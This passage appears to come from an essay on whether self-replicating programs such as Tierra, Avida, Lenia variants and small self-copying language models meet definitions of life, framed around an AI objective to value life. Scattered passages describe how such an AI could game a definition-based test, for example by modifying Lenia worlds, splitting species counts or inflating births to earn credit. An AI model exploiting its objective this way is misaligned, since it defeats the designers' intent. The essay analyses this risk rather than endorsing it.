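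The definitions don't specify where errors must come from, so mutations that the software inserts on purpose still count as variation. Radiation also damages DNA from outside. The programs vary even without inserted mutations. Ray found that once parasites had evolved, evolution continued with mutation turned off because the parasites moved pieces of code between programs. In LaBar's experiment, none of the random replicators of length 15 or 30 copied itself exactly, even at a mutation rate of zero.

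It is less clear whether some of Tierra's later programs meet the copying requirement. A parasite can't reproduce without a host and a social program can't reproduce alone, so a test applied to one program at a time might exclude both. The same test would exclude a single rabbit, or a virus outside a cell.

The main disagreement is over whether programs that depend on a host can count as alive. A Tierra program is about 80 instructions long. The host system executes the instructions, searches for patterns, keeps programs from overwriting each other, divides up processor time and removes old programs. The usual defense is that viruses depend on hosts too, so anyone who accepts viruses as alive can't reject Tierra's programs merely for needing a host.

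Adami argues that computer viruses physically occupy a computer's memory and replicate in it, so self-copying programs belong "on an equal footing" with the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides*. He considers Avida's programs real even though their world is simulated, much as bacteria in a laboratory dish are real even though their surroundings are artificial.

Whether a program is more like a bacterium or a virus depends on whether the system that runs it counts as its environment or its host. Ray treated the memory, processor and operating system as part of the environment. On that view, Tierra's ancestor program is free-living, like a bacterium in a pond, and only the parasites are like viruses. But a program doesn't build any part of the system that executes it. A programmer implemented the "divide" command and Avida's copy instruction, whereas a bacterium uses its own genes to build the enzymes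 that copy its DNA.

In this respect the programs are closer to viruses than to bacteria, and even that comparison is generous. The cell a virus enters is alive and can evolve defences, while Tierra's interpreter changes only when a person rewrites it. The reply about viruses defeats the rule that anything dependent on a host is not alive, but it doesn't show that programs and viruses are equally dependent. A definition could allow as much dependence as a virus has and still exclude the programs. NASA's requirement that life be "self-sustaining" excludes them on either reading, because people keep the computer running and the interpreter isn't part of what evolves.

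The programs also fail NASA's requirement that life be a chemical system. Ray compares machine instructions to amino acids, and Adami describes different instruction sets as different kinds of chemistry. These comparisons helped them design systems in which programs can evolve, but the programs are still not molecules.

A definition that required a physical system instead of a chemical one would be much easier to meet. Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami (2014), in *Is information a selectable trait?*, stress that Avida's programs must physically copy their information, line by line, from one place in memory to another. Adami holds that the electric charges that store a program are as real as biochemical molecules. If designers replaced "chemical" with "physical", perhaps to include unfamiliar kinds of alien life, the definition would probably include Avida's programs too. Ray once described programs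 on a virtual computer as "nothing more than data" on the real one, but he was explaining why they were safe, not discussing whether they were alive.

### Ray's own definition

Ray would consider a system living if it was "self-replicating, and capable of open-ended evolution", a definition that doesn't mention chemistry or hosts. He added that synthetic life should evolve structures or processes that its creator neither designed nor foresaw. He excluded ordinary computer viruses because they were unlikely to evolve. He thought his own programs qualified. They had evolved parasites, hyper-parasites and cheaters from one simple ancestor, and he concluded that "it is rather easy to create life".

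The later history of his populations is less encouraging. In the long runs where selection favoured neither short nor long programs, lengths stayed in the 80s for between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions, then jumped to about 400 to 800 within another million or two. Plenty of turnover followed, but Ray saw none of these populations evolve substantially longer programs, in runs of up to 2.86 billion instructions. Two of them died out, possibly because the longer programs accumulated too many mutations to copy themselves accurately. In one run where selection favoured large programs, lengths passed 23,000 with no obvious limit, though longer programs aren't necessarily more complex.

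In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2002), Standish directly measured complexity in a run that favoured neither short nor long programs, and found no increase. *Creativity in Evolution* accepts that systems of this kind can count as open-ended in the sense that new, successful individuals keep appearing. But it describes the kinds of innovation as "generally fairly restricted", and sorts those seen in Tierra into just two broad categories.

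These findings suggest that Tierra's programs fail Ray's own definition, though this inference depends on what "open-ended" means. Tierra passes if new winners only have to keep appearing, but it seems to fall short if evolution has to keep producing greater complexity or new kinds of innovation. A defender could say that Ray required only the capacity for open-ended evolution, which a bigger soup or a longer run might reveal, but that possibility is a weak reason to call the existing programs alive. Rennard, writing 13 years after Ray's paper, listed Tierra among the field's remarkable achievements and still saw no strong demonstration that life could be created in a computer.

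Avida's standard environment probably does worse by Ray's definition. The lineage that Lenski and colleagues followed could perform all nine tasks from its 306th step onwards, after which the environment had no further tasks to reward. The programs could still become faster at copying themselves, but that is narrow progress. The researchers had also chosen the tasks in advance, although they hadn't foreseen how the programs would perform them.

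Adding open-ended evolution to an AI's membership test would therefore make the test harder to satisfy with programs like these, but it could also exclude living things. Rennard describes a related definition by the philosopher Mark Bedau, in which life depends on a population's unending capacity to find new adaptations. Rennard objects that a population might evolve little for a long time while its members were plainly alive. Horseshoe crabs have kept much the same shape for hundreds of millions of years, and an AI that judged their capacity for open-ended evolution by that record might conclude that they have none.

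## Do Lenia patterns and newer digital replicators meet it?

Most patterns in Lenia, a continuous version of Conway's Game of Life, don't meet the Darwinian definition, although they look much more alive than the programs in Tierra or Avida. They hold themselves together, but they have almost no inherited differences for selection to act on. Flow-Lenia, a later variant, probably does meet the minimal definition. Two other recent systems, one that starts from random programs and one made up of very small language models, meet it more clearly.

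*From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, 2024) describes two traditions in artificial-life research. Researchers in the evolutionary tradition, which includes Avida, look for multiplication, variation and heredity. Those in the ecological tradition look for individuals that maintain themselves when disturbed, and often work with cellular automata such as Lenia. A Darwinian test of Lenia therefore uses a standard that researchers in its own tradition don't emphasise.

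### How Lenia works

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule, and each cell's next state depends on the cells near it. In the Game of Life, every cell is either on or off. An off cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and an on cell stays on if two or three are. Bert Chan, an independent researcher in Hong Kong, made all of this gradual. In the system that Chan (2018), in *Lenia*, described, a cell can have any value from 0 to 1, it responds to a wide circular neighbourhood, and it changes only slightly at each step:

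A(t+dt) = clip( A(t) + dt · G(K * A(t)), 0, 1 )

A(t) is the grid at time t. K is the kernel, a set of weights that usually form one or more rings and add up to 1, so K * A(t) gives each cell a weighted average of the values around it. The growth function G turns that average, u, into a number between −1 and 1. A common choice is

G(u) = 2 · exp( −(u − μ)² / 2σ² ) − 1

Growth is highest when the average equals μ and decreases on both sides, faster if σ is small. The clip function sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.

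Suppose μ = 0.3, σ = 0.03 and dt = 0.1, and a simplified kernel gives each of the eight nearest neighbours a weight of 1/8. A cell at the edge of a pattern has the value 0.5. Four of its neighbours are at 0.66 and the other four are empty, so the average is 0.33. Then G(0.33) = 2 · exp(−0.5) − 1 ≈ 0.21, and the cell's new value is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.21 ≈ 0.52. If the four neighbours were at 0.72 instead, the average would be 0.36 and the growth −0.73, so the cell would drop to about 0.43. Empty space stays empty because clipping keeps a cell with nothing around it at 0, even though its growth is almost exactly −1.

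A pattern survives if growth and decay balance across its whole body, and it moves if it grows at the front and decays at the back. Chan found more than 400 "species" of such patterns and sorted them into 18 families. Many resemble microscopic organisms, and he described the patterns as resilient and adaptive. He also listed nine capabilities of life, including self-regulation, growth and reproduction, and thought Lenia achieved many of them. He named self-replication as the exception, saying it was "yet to be discovered".

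The original patterns therefore failed the first item on the checklist. They also depend heavily on the host system. *Continuous Game of Life* (2026) cites work showing that Lenia's gliders, the patterns that travel across the grid, tend to become unstable and vanish as the time step shrinks towards zero. The time step is a software setting that the patterns cannot influence.

### Patterns that divide

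Chan (2020) reported division two years later, in *Lenia and Expanded Universe*. He added more dimensions, more kernels and extra grids that influence one another, and found that self-replication was "not rare" under the extended rules. Usually a pattern develops two similar parts, and each part grows into a full pattern, drifts away and can divide again. In some worlds, patterns rarely divide until they crowd together, and then division spreads in a wave. *Continuous Game of Life* also reports clear self-replicating units in a simpler system related to Lenia.

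Some of these patterns seem to copy themselves, though the evidence is mostly visual. Chan picked out patterns by eye from the results of a semi-automatic search, and left it to future work to develop software that could count individuals and births.

The second item, heritable variation, is a bigger problem. Chan calls the rule's settings the "genotype" and the grid's values the "phenotype", but all the patterns in a world share one genotype. Changing a setting changes it for every pattern, so no pattern can inherit a setting that its neighbour lacks.

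Evolution is possible under a fixed rule. All organisms on Earth live under the same physics, and they differ because each has its own DNA. *Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers achieved something similar with self-copying loops in older cellular automata. Christopher Langton's 1984 loops copied themselves without variation, but Hiroki Sayama's 1999 version evolved. The states of a loop's cells encode instructions for building a new loop. Most Lenia patterns seem to have no such instructions, and their resilience probably makes inheritance harder, because a pattern that returns to its usual shape after a disturbance erases any difference the disturbance made.

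The best counterexample is a group of worlds that Chan calls "Aquarium", in which one set of rules supports several stable forms. Some travel in a straight line, while others circle or stay still. If circling patterns mostly had circling offspring, that would be a weak kind of heritable variation. But a pattern can switch to another form when it collides or divides, and there are only a few forms, so selection would have little heritable variation to act on.

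Research papers often describe Lenia patterns as evolving, usually because a separate program is breeding them. Lorantos and Spector (2025), in *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking*, ran such a program for 2,500 generations at a time. It ranked patterns by how stable, distinctive and unusual they were. Compared with ranking by stability alone, this raised the variety of the final collection by 0.91%. Other software copies, alters and chooses these patterns, as it does with Hintze's bus schedules. An AI could still get credit for them if its membership test required only that a thing be a product of evolution.

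A test learned from examples might make a different mistake. An AI that had learned to recognise life from videos of living things might well accept a Lenia glider, which looks like a microorganism, and reject an Avida program, which is a list of instructions, even though only the program evolves.

### Flow-Lenia: patterns with their own parameters

Flow-Lenia gives patterns something of their own to pass on. *Flow-Lenia* (2022) introduced the system, and the 2025 paper by Plantec and colleagues, which has the same main title, studied evolution in it over much longer runs. Cell values now represent amounts of matter. The growth function no longer creates or destroys any of it, and instead sets how attractive each place is. Matter then moves with the flow

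F = (1 − α)∇U − α∇A

where ∇U points towards more attractive places, ∇A points towards more crowded ones, and α rises from 0 to 1 as a cell fills up. Matter therefore gathers in attractive places until they become crowded, and then spreads out. The total stays the same.

This makes compact patterns much easier to find. Plantec and colleagues tried the same 105 random settings in Lenia and Flow-Lenia. Most produced compact patterns in Flow-Lenia, while in Lenia most led to an empty grid or a pattern that spread without limit.

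In the main experiments, the matter in each cell carries 45 numbers as it moves. These set how strongly each of 45 kernels affects it, so patterns that follow different rules can share a grid. When matter from two patterns flows into the same cell, the cell keeps only one set of numbers, chosen at random with better odds for the larger stream. A pattern can convert another pattern's matter this way, and this is the only way it can grow in the basic version, where the amount of matter is fixed.

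The mutations come from outside the patterns. The software occasionally shifts the numbers in a 10 × 10 square of cells by random amounts. Changing a single cell would rarely have a lasting effect, because its neighbours would soon overrun it.

Plantec and colleagues ran these worlds for 500,000 steps and repeated each simulation five times. Some sets of numbers took over territory and others went extinct. Some mutants survived, and a few sets formed stable structures together without displacing each other. When the researchers plotted every set from a run, they saw branching trees.

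The trees are better evidence of heritable variation than of selection, although the researchers take them as a clear sign that some sets are fitter than others. Inherited changes form a tree even if none of them affects fitness. The researchers also found that raising the mutation rate increased the number of coexisting sets less than proportionally. They read this as a sign of competition, but the same result could occur if equally good sets won or lost limited space by luck. Selection is still likely, because the numbers affect how matter moves and whether a pattern holds together. A control run with numbers that had no effect would make the case for selection much stronger.

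Two changes that should have helped evolution didn't clearly do so. One version made patterns lose mass unless they found food, and another regularly removed matter and added new patterns. Plantec and colleagues measured evolutionary activity, a score that rises as inherited parameter sets persist or spread. Both versions scored higher than the basic one before the researchers corrected for the total amount of matter, but lower afterward.

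It is also unclear what is copying itself. Patterns divide in some Flow-Lenia worlds, but the researchers tracked sets of numbers in the long runs. A set can spread by converting the matter next to it, with no parent or offspring, and they often saw what looked like one creature made of parts with different numbers. They counted every distinct set as a species, though they acknowledge that this may not capture what a species is. An AI that got credit for each species could easily exploit that definition, since two sets that differ only in the tenth decimal place would count as two species.

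Later work has found more varied worlds without settling these questions. In *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist*, Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025) used a search program that sets its own goals, such as a certain level of evolutionary activity, and adjusts the world's settings to reach them. They also changed the rule for selecting between competing sets of numbers in a cell, so that a set suited to local conditions could survive against a larger stream. This rule gave the most evolutionary activity of those they tried. They found behaviour that looked like feeding, colonies, and species splitting apart on either side of a barrier. On larger grids, they saw structures bigger than the whole original grid.

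Michel and colleagues describe these only as qualitative resemblances to biology. In *MaCE*, Papadopoulos and Guichard (2025) present a simpler way to conserve matter in Lenia and report only "hints of intrinsic evolution". For an AI with the objective of valuing life, the search method may matter more than any one of these worlds. If the AI got credit for variety, it could use the same kind of program to look for worlds that scored well.

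### Replicators from random programs

Flow-Lenia's designers built in a way for patterns to pass on their parameters. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, gave their programs no such mechanism and no goal, and replicators appeared anyway. Their main experiment began with 131,072 programs, each consisting of 64 random bytes. The programming language has only ten instructions, so most bytes do nothing. The programs interact in three steps:

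1. The system picks two programs at random and joins them into one string of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the string as a program, which can overwrite any part of itself, including the half that came from the other program.
3. It cuts the string in the middle and puts both halves back.

At first, these interactions mostly change a few bytes. But in some runs a sequence appears that copies itself over whatever the system joins to it. If every copy converted one new partner per round, a single replicator would fill the population in 17 rounds, since 2¹⁷ = 131,072. In practice it takes somewhat longer, because copies increasingly meet other copies. Replicators took over within 16,000 rounds in about 40% of runs.

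Replicators arose even without random mutations, because the programs change one another's code when they interact. But none arose in one very minimal programming language, even though replicators are possible in it.

The replicators meet the first three items on the checklist. They copy themselves, their copies can inherit changes, and variants that copy themselves better displace the others. They also come closer than Avida's random replicators to meeting a requirement that life arise without a designer. Avida's language has built-in instructions for reproduction, and researchers picked out its random replicators by testing. The programs in *Computational Life* can copy only one byte at a time, so a copying loop has to form before they can replicate, and nobody picks out the replicators. People still chose the language and decided that programs would meet in pairs. An objective that excluded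 these replicators would have to rule out designed worlds as well as designed organisms.

### Language models that copy themselves with errors

In 2024, Nisioti and colleagues imagined a future in which language models replicate as Tierra's programs do. Hintze has since made very small language models that do this, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. In the main experiments, each model produces a text that its offspring inherit, and the mistakes it makes in that text are the mutations.

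All the mistakes in the first lineage were fatal. Hintze then added text that had no function, to find out whether harmless mistakes would be inherited. In one surviving mutant, "ever" had become "evs." in this text. All 20 of its offspring had the same change, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those.

Selection worked too. Hintze started a population of 100 from a model that copied itself exactly only about 5.5% of the time. After 16 generations the rate was 92%, and all 88 working models had inherited the same two mutations. These models therefore meet the minimal Darwinian definition, but they depend heavily on their host, which runs the inherited text, trains the offspring and draws the next text from them. Hintze compares this to a virus's dependence on a cell. He also notes that an existing AI model wrote the first ancestor, so the experiments don't show how such a replicator could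 arise without a designer.

An earlier version of the population experiment chose parents by how few resources they used to make a copy, without checking whether the copies worked. A mutant that hardly trained its offspring used very few resources, so it filled 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. An AI credited for the number of births could do something similar if nobody checked whether the newborn organisms could reproduce.

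In a separate experiment, offspring inherited their parent's weights directly, with random changes. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. At the highest rate, most populations died out, but 12 survived because their models had come to disable the step that altered the weights. For 20 generations, every offspring in these 12 populations had exactly the same weights as its parent. This fits his argument that selection favours perfect copying wherever it is possible.

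Organisms can't evolve perfect copying, because it would take too many resources and chance outweighs the tiny benefit of the last improvements. A computer can copies files exactly using almost no extra resources. Hintze concludes that the frozen populations can no longer evolve, and so no longer meet the Darwinian definition.

The frozen models still copy themselves, and do it better than before, so it is odd that they stopped meeting a definition of life as a result of selection. They might still count as "capable of" evolution, in NASA's wording, because a hardware fault or a programmer could bring mutation back. But if outside intervention counts, almost any file that copies itself has the same capacity, and the requirement of variation excludes very little.

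A membership test would also need a limit on how long a population can go without change before it stops counting as life. Hintze's 20 generations amount to 2,000 births per population. The bacterium *E. coli* acquires roughly one mutation per thousand divisions, so 2,000 divisions would produce no mutation about 13% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135). A test with Hintze's numbers as its cut-off would sometimes reject ordinary bacteria.

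Refusing credit for exact copies may not solve the problem either. Hintze tested a version of this in 80 more populations by giving no fitness to offspring identical to their parent. All 80 died out, some because they accumulated harmful mutations and others because too few offspring differed from their parent.

None of these results applies yet to the large models that people use. Hintze also had Qwen3-0.6B, a small pre-trained model, teach a new model from scratch. With the most training he tried, the new model beat random guessing on a set of benchmarks by about a third as much as its parent did. He considers populations of good copies infeasible for now because making each one costs too much.

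### The systems compared

A Darwinian membership test excludes ordinary Lenia patterns, but a capable agent might soon get around it. Flow-Lenia differs from Lenia only in its software, so an AI already running Lenia patterns could make the same changes to get credit for them. The table omits NASA's requirement that life be chemical because it would exclude every system listed.

| System | Copying | Heritable variation | Selection | What the host supplies |
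|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Yes | Yes | Yes | Interpreter, processor time, removal of old programs |
| Avida | Yes | Yes | Yes | Interpreter, copy instruction, rewards for tasks |
| Original Lenia | None known in 2018 | No | No | Update rule |
| Extended Lenia | Some patterns divide | Little or none | Little or none | Update rule, with the same settings everywhere |
| Flow-Lenia | Parameter sets spread, and some patterns divide | Yes | Probably | Update rule, mutations, choice between competing parameter sets |
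| *Computational Life* | Yes, once replicators arise | Yes | Yes | Interpreter, random pairing |
| Hintze's models that inherit a text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Running the text, training, sampling |
| Hintze's frozen populations | Yes, exactly | No new variation | Only on differences that already exist | Sampling, running the copying program |

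## Is a program that meets the definition alive, or a model of life?

Someone can accept that Avida's programs copy themselves, vary and undergo selection, and still deny that they are alive. Strong artificial life is the claim that some programs are literally living things. Most of its critics accept that people could make life in a laboratory, perhaps from unfamiliar chemicals, but doubt that programming alone could do it. The debate was most active in the 1990s and ended unresolved. In *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, Chu and Ho (2007) found no convincing example of a living system in a computer, but also no hard argument that life can't be modelled as a computation.

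### Langton and functionalism

Christopher Langton, who coined the term "artificial life", hoped to build models so lifelike that they would stop being models and become examples of life. In *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, Boden (1998) quotes his view that life is "a property of the organization of matter", not of the matter itself.

Langton also argued that any definition broad enough to include all known biological life will include some computer processes, so people who accept such a definition must count those processes as alive. Olson (1997) quotes this argument in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*. It holds for Trifonov's formula, but not for every definition. "Cells, and the viruses that infect them" covers all known life and no programs. Langton could object that this only lists what happens to exist on Earth, but he would be assuming that the material doesn't matter,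 which is what he needed to show.

The assumption comes from functionalism, a view first developed for minds, which identifies a thing by what it does, not what it is made of. In Rennard's example, cars, planes and roller skates are all means of transport. The philosopher Elliott Sober applied functionalism to artificial life in 1992, and Rennard quotes Sober's later summary of the strong claim: "the idea that computers are instances of biological process".

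Functionalism may be right about some properties of living things and wrong about others. In a 2014 blog post, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel compared asking whether digital life-forms are alive to asking whether an artificial liver is a liver. A machine that cleans a patient's blood does at least part of a liver's job, while a program that only calculates what a liver would do to the blood doesn't clean it. But a program that copies its own instructions does make a real copy. Goertzel concluded that some fairly simple digital life-forms are alive by any sensible definition that isn't tied to biological materials. He treated their simplicity as a separate matter.

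The physicist Steen Rasmussen argued more directly, also in 1992, that life in a computer is possible because a universal computer can simulate any physical process, life is a physical process, and we have criteria for telling living things from non-living ones. Rennard considers the premise about computers a matter of faith. Even if it is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a computer can simulate a process, such as a house fire, without that process occurring.

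### Real programs in a simulated world

Adami argues that a computer can do more than simulate, and uses waves as an example. A programmer can study a wave by solving an equation, and the computer then holds numbers that describe a wave. The programmer can also make neighbouring memory locations interact as if springs connected them. A disturbance in one location then travels through the memory, and Adami regards this as a real wave because electric charges carry it. For the same reason, he regards Avida's programs as physical and real, even though their world is simulated.

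A wave in a computer's memory can still be real even though the charges don't push on each other as springs would. The processor reads each value, works out the next one and writes it back. People in a stadium wave don't push their neighbours either. Neither kind of wave can rock a boat, however. The example shows that computers can contain real instances of some processes, but it leaves open whether life is one of them.

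Adami also argues that there is no barrier between real and artificial life, because Alan Turing showed that universal computers can all simulate one another. But Turing's result is about what computers can calculate, and it gives no reason to believe that being alive is a matter of calculating.

Robert Pennock, a philosopher on the Avida team, makes a narrower claim. "Avida is not a simulation of evolution; it is an instance of it," he told Zimmer (2005). His reason is that the programs replicate, mutate and compete, which is all that natural selection requires. *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (LaBar, Hintze and Adami, 2016) calls Avida an instantiation of Darwinian evolution for much the same reason.

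A spreadsheet can calculate that a variant with 5% more offspring will outnumber its rival by 131 to 1 after a hundred generations, but it contains no variants. After the same number of generations, an Avida population with two such variants would contain roughly 131 copies of one for every copy of the other, without anyone calculating the ratio. The International Society for Artificial Life's *introduction to digital evolution* adds that nobody calls evolution in plants a simulation of evolution in animals.

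Pennock makes a more qualified argument in *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence* (2007). A simulation captures some properties of its target and omits others, and people's purposes determine which properties are relevant. Whether something is a simulation or an instance can therefore depend on the context. Avida is a very crude model for a biologist studying how moths' wings evolved, but a biologist studying whether complex functions can evolve through simpler ones can use it to experiment on something that evolves.

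This helps to answer the writer Steve Talbott's complaint, reprinted in The Nature Institute's *Digital Evolution?*, that Adami doesn't claim his digital organisms' parameters correspond to those of real entities. That would be a serious fault in a model of bacteria, but it matters much less if Avida's programs are themselves evolving.

Pennock is more cautious about saying that digital organisms are alive than about saying that they evolve. If natural selection is central to the definition of life, he told Zimmer, "then these things count". On metabolism, he said, "Maybe not quite yet, but getting pretty close." The New Atlantis reports that he finds it increasingly difficult to doubt that digital organisms are alive. He gives good evidence that they evolve, but this shows that they are alive only if natural selection is central to the definition of life.

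### Can a simulation be the real thing?

The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee held that even a very good simulation is not a realisation, his word for a real instance, according to lecture notes from Indiana University. His readers disagree about how far he took this. Bedau counts him among those who ridicule the idea that a computer simulation could be literally alive. Olson lists him among those who gave the idea at least guarded support, because Pattee also asked why life should be restricted to non-symbolic environments if it isn't restricted to Earth or to carbon. On Olson's reading, a program might be alive, but resembling living things would not be enough to show it.

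Pattee also wrote in 1995 that "Artificial Life must be compared with a real or an artificial nonliving world," a line quoted in Indiana University's *The logical Mechanisms of Life*. Evan Dorn, a member of Adami's laboratory, has made such a nonliving world in Avida. According to Zimmer, Dorn filled it with random instructions, all equally common, and added self-copying programs while he gradually lowered the mutation rate. Once the rate was low enough for the programs to survive, they took over. Some instructions became much more common and others rare, and the same pattern appeared every time he repeated the experiment. The programs measurably change their world, but a crystal growing in a solution does too, so this isn't enough to show that they are alive.

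Harnad (1993), in *Artificial Life*, gives the best-known argument against living programs. It has three premises:

1. A program manipulates symbols according to their shapes.
2. The symbols stand for planets, heat or organisms only because people interpret them that way.
3. Whether something is hot, moving or alive doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

He concludes that virtual organisms are "no more alive than a virtual furnace is hot". He suggests calling them weak artificial life, meaning programs that only help people study life. He later learned that Sober had already proposed this term.

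In a pub in Flanders, Langton had asked Harnad to suppose that a computer held a complete description of the early Earth, and that life evolved in it until a virtual Langton and a virtual Harnad were having the same conversation. Every property of the real biosphere would have a counterpart in the computer, so Langton asked how Harnad could deny that the virtual life was real. Harnad accepted the whole supposition but replied that the counterparts would still only be descriptions, like the sentences in an extremely detailed book.

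This is a good reply to Langton, whose imagined biosphere consists of descriptions. It works less well against Avida, where programs copy themselves whether or not anyone interprets them. One pattern of charges causes a matching pattern to form elsewhere in memory, and this would still happen if everyone forgot what the instructions meant.

Harnad's argument builds on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who doesn't understand Chinese answers questions in it by following rules. Thompson (1997) makes a similar argument against both computational theories of mind and purely computational life. According to Rennard, others have argued that Searle's example doesn't apply to artificial life.

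A person with pencil and paper could run Tierra in place of a computer. The ancestor program needs 839 instructions to make its first copy of itself, which would take about two hours and twenty minutes at ten seconds per instruction. With enough paper and a few thousand helpers, parasites might eventually evolve. Most people would find it absurd to call the marks on the paper alive, and that counts against strong artificial life. But it would be much less absurd to say the strings of instructions had evolved, since the helpers would have copied them with errors and some strings would have left more copies than others.

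Harnad also thinks that if we had a complete physical description of a system, we could still wonder whether it had a mind, but not whether it was alive. If he is right, people who know exactly what Avida's programs do can disagree only about which physical facts the word "alive" requires.

### Metabolism

Boden argues that what is missing is metabolism, a term she says people use in three senses. The weakest is depending on energy. Langton and Ray point out that programs meet this requirement, since cutting the power destroys them. In a stronger sense, each individual has a finite supply of energy for its activities and dies if it can't get more. She thinks biologists normally mean a third sense, in which an organism also uses energy to build and maintain its own body through closely linked chemical processes.

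The table applies these senses to four cases. The norns come from Creatures, a computer game with simulated biochemistry. The tortoises are robots that the scientist Grey Walter built around 1950. They interrupted their activities to recharge. The entries for Avida are inferences from Boden's definitions.

| Case | Depends on energy | Has its own energy supply | Builds and maintains its body |
|---|---|---|---|
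| Avida program | Yes | Only a share of processor time | No |
| Norn | Yes, through the computer | Only in simulation | Only in simulation |
| Robot tortoise | Yes | Yes, a battery | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The main designer of the computer game Creatures regarded its characters, called norns, as primitive forms of life. Norns have 255 virtual chemicals, which model such things as digestion, hormones and the immune system. Boden replies that norns contain no actual glucose and have no actual metabolism.

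Adami likens processor time in Avida to food. Processor time is real, unlike a norn's glucose, but it doesn't maintain the programs. If a program has a body, it is a pattern of charges in a memory chip. In ordinary computer memory, these charges leak away within a fraction of a second unless the hardware refreshes them. The hardware does this for any data in that memory, whereas a bacterium has to repair itself.

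Boden's argument for why life should need metabolism at all is harder to assess. She considers the objection that scientists have been willing to add evolution to the list of vital properties, so they could also remove metabolism. She answers that evolution has a claim to a place on the list because it explains so much of biology, and that there is no comparable reason to remove metabolism. If anything, she thinks, advances in biochemistry have made metabolism look more essential.

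Biochemists have only studied life on Earth, so their work can't establish that everything alive must metabolise. Darwinian definitions have the same difficulty, which Rennard discusses as the small sample problem. Boden adds that Darwinian definitions would exclude an engineered organism that couldn't vary, even if it ate and grew. Her own requirement, metabolism, seems to exclude viruses, so people who think viruses are alive would have to weaken it.

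Koh and Ling keep a requirement for metabolism in *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life* but interpret it so that some programs pass. They require seven things:

- a program
- a way for the program to change
- a boundary
- a source of energy
- the ability to regenerate or reproduce
- the ability to adapt
- separation between internal processes

An incomplete thing also counts as alive if it contains a program and can take over another system for its own purposes, as a virus takes over a cell.

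They conclude that computer viruses are alive. Viruses that infect the bootloader, which starts the operating system, meet all seven requirements, and the others qualify in the way biological viruses do. Artificial immune systems, which are programs that multiply the components responding to a threat, also qualify. Operating systems don't, because they neither improve themselves nor reproduce. Messages on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, also fail to qualify, although researchers have studied them as digital organisms.

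These verdicts depend on how loosely one reads each requirement. Koh and Ling accept that a computer virus metabolises because it uses electricity and processing time, which meets only the weakest of Boden's senses of metabolism. Yet they reject the idea that an operating system "infects" the computer scientists who work on it, calling it overstretched. A Darwinian definition would give different results, excluding ordinary computer viruses and including Avida's programs. Anyone who says that digital organisms are alive therefore has to specify which ones and by what definition.

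### Making one's own parts and boundary

Maturana and Varela's theory of autopoiesis gives another reason to deny that programs are alive. It defines a living thing as a network that makes its own components and boundary. The reactions in a cell, for example, make the membrane that holds them together.

Maturana and Varela leave reproduction and evolution out of the definition of life, because a thing has to exist as a unit before it can reproduce. They suggest that the first cells may have been alive without being able to reproduce, and may have multiplied only when something happened to break them in two. Boden describes a simulation of such a cell, published by Milan Zeleny in 1977:

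1. A catalyst turns two units of raw material into a link.
2. Links join into chains.
3. A chain closes into a ring around the catalyst and forms a membrane.
4. Raw material can pass through the membrane, but the catalyst and loose links can't escape.
5. If part of the membrane breaks down, links bond again and close the gap.

The simulated cell meets the general definition of autopoiesis, but Zeleny, Maturana and Varela did not consider it alive, because they require living things to be autopoietic in physical space.

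Tierra's programs would seem to fail the definition even without that requirement, which someone who believes in living programs might call a prejudice in favour of physical bodies. Zeleny's cell makes and repairs its own boundary, whereas Tierra's interpreter sets where each program begins and ends and prevents other programs from overwriting it.

Autopoiesis also has problems as a definition of life. Rennard argues that Bénard cells, the regular currents that form in a layer of liquid heated from below, are autopoietic in physical space but plainly not alive. He also points out that a system either is or isn't autopoietic, which fits badly with the view that life emerged gradually.

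### What and where is the organism?

Olson asks what the supposed organism is made of and where it is, and finds difficulties with every answer. If it is a pattern of information, it can't develop and die as a living thing must, because patterns don't change. Editing a program only changes one copy of it or produces a different program. Calling the pattern alive is like calling the species *Elephas maximus* alive instead of the elephants. If the organism is an electronic process, then an elephant's metabolism, which is also a highly organised process, should be an organism too, and there would be two elephants wherever we thought there was one.

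Some researchers suggest that a simulated organism lives in a virtual world. Olson objects that, by the same reasoning, Tolkien would have created real hobbits by writing about them. Programs specify their worlds in far more detail than novels do, but added detail doesn't make a description more likely to be true of anything.

The remaining possibility is that the organism is a material object made of metal and silicon inside the computer. It would be more like a vegetable than an animal, and it would leave "a wiry corpse" when the program stopped. Olson thinks this is the most defensible view and calls it bold but not obviously absurd. It is also the closest to the view of Adami, who holds that the programs are physical.

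Even on this view, organisms are difficult to count. Tierra's ancestor has 80 instructions of five bits each, so it can be stored in 400 bits. A modern computer may keep those bits in main memory, copy some of them to the processor's cache and later move them to a disk. It is unclear whether that makes one organism or several, or whether the organism survives the move. Biologists also have trouble counting strawberry plants joined by runners, so this difficulty doesn't refute the view. But an elephant's metabolism holds its matter together as one living thing, and nothing comparable seems to unite the 400 bits except the host system's record of where the program is stored.

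### Evolution is enough for the objective

People often treat evidence that Avida's programs evolve as evidence that they are alive. The argument needs another premise:

1. Avida's programs copy themselves with heritable variation and undergo selection.
2. Anything that does this is alive.
3. Therefore, Avida's programs are alive.

The evidence for the first statement is strong. Boden and the theorists of autopoiesis could accept it, because they dispute the second. Olson's questions are about organisms, and a string can evolve whether or not it is one. Harnad's argument doesn't undermine the first statement either, because the copying in Avida happens however anyone interprets it.

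If an objective defines life in Darwinian terms, a program that meets the definition counts as alive for that objective, whether or not it is really alive. In the same way, if a museum lets children in free and defines a child as anyone under 18, a 17-year-old soldier gets in free even if the staff don't consider him a child. An AI could agree with everything Boden says about metabolism and still get credit for running Avida.

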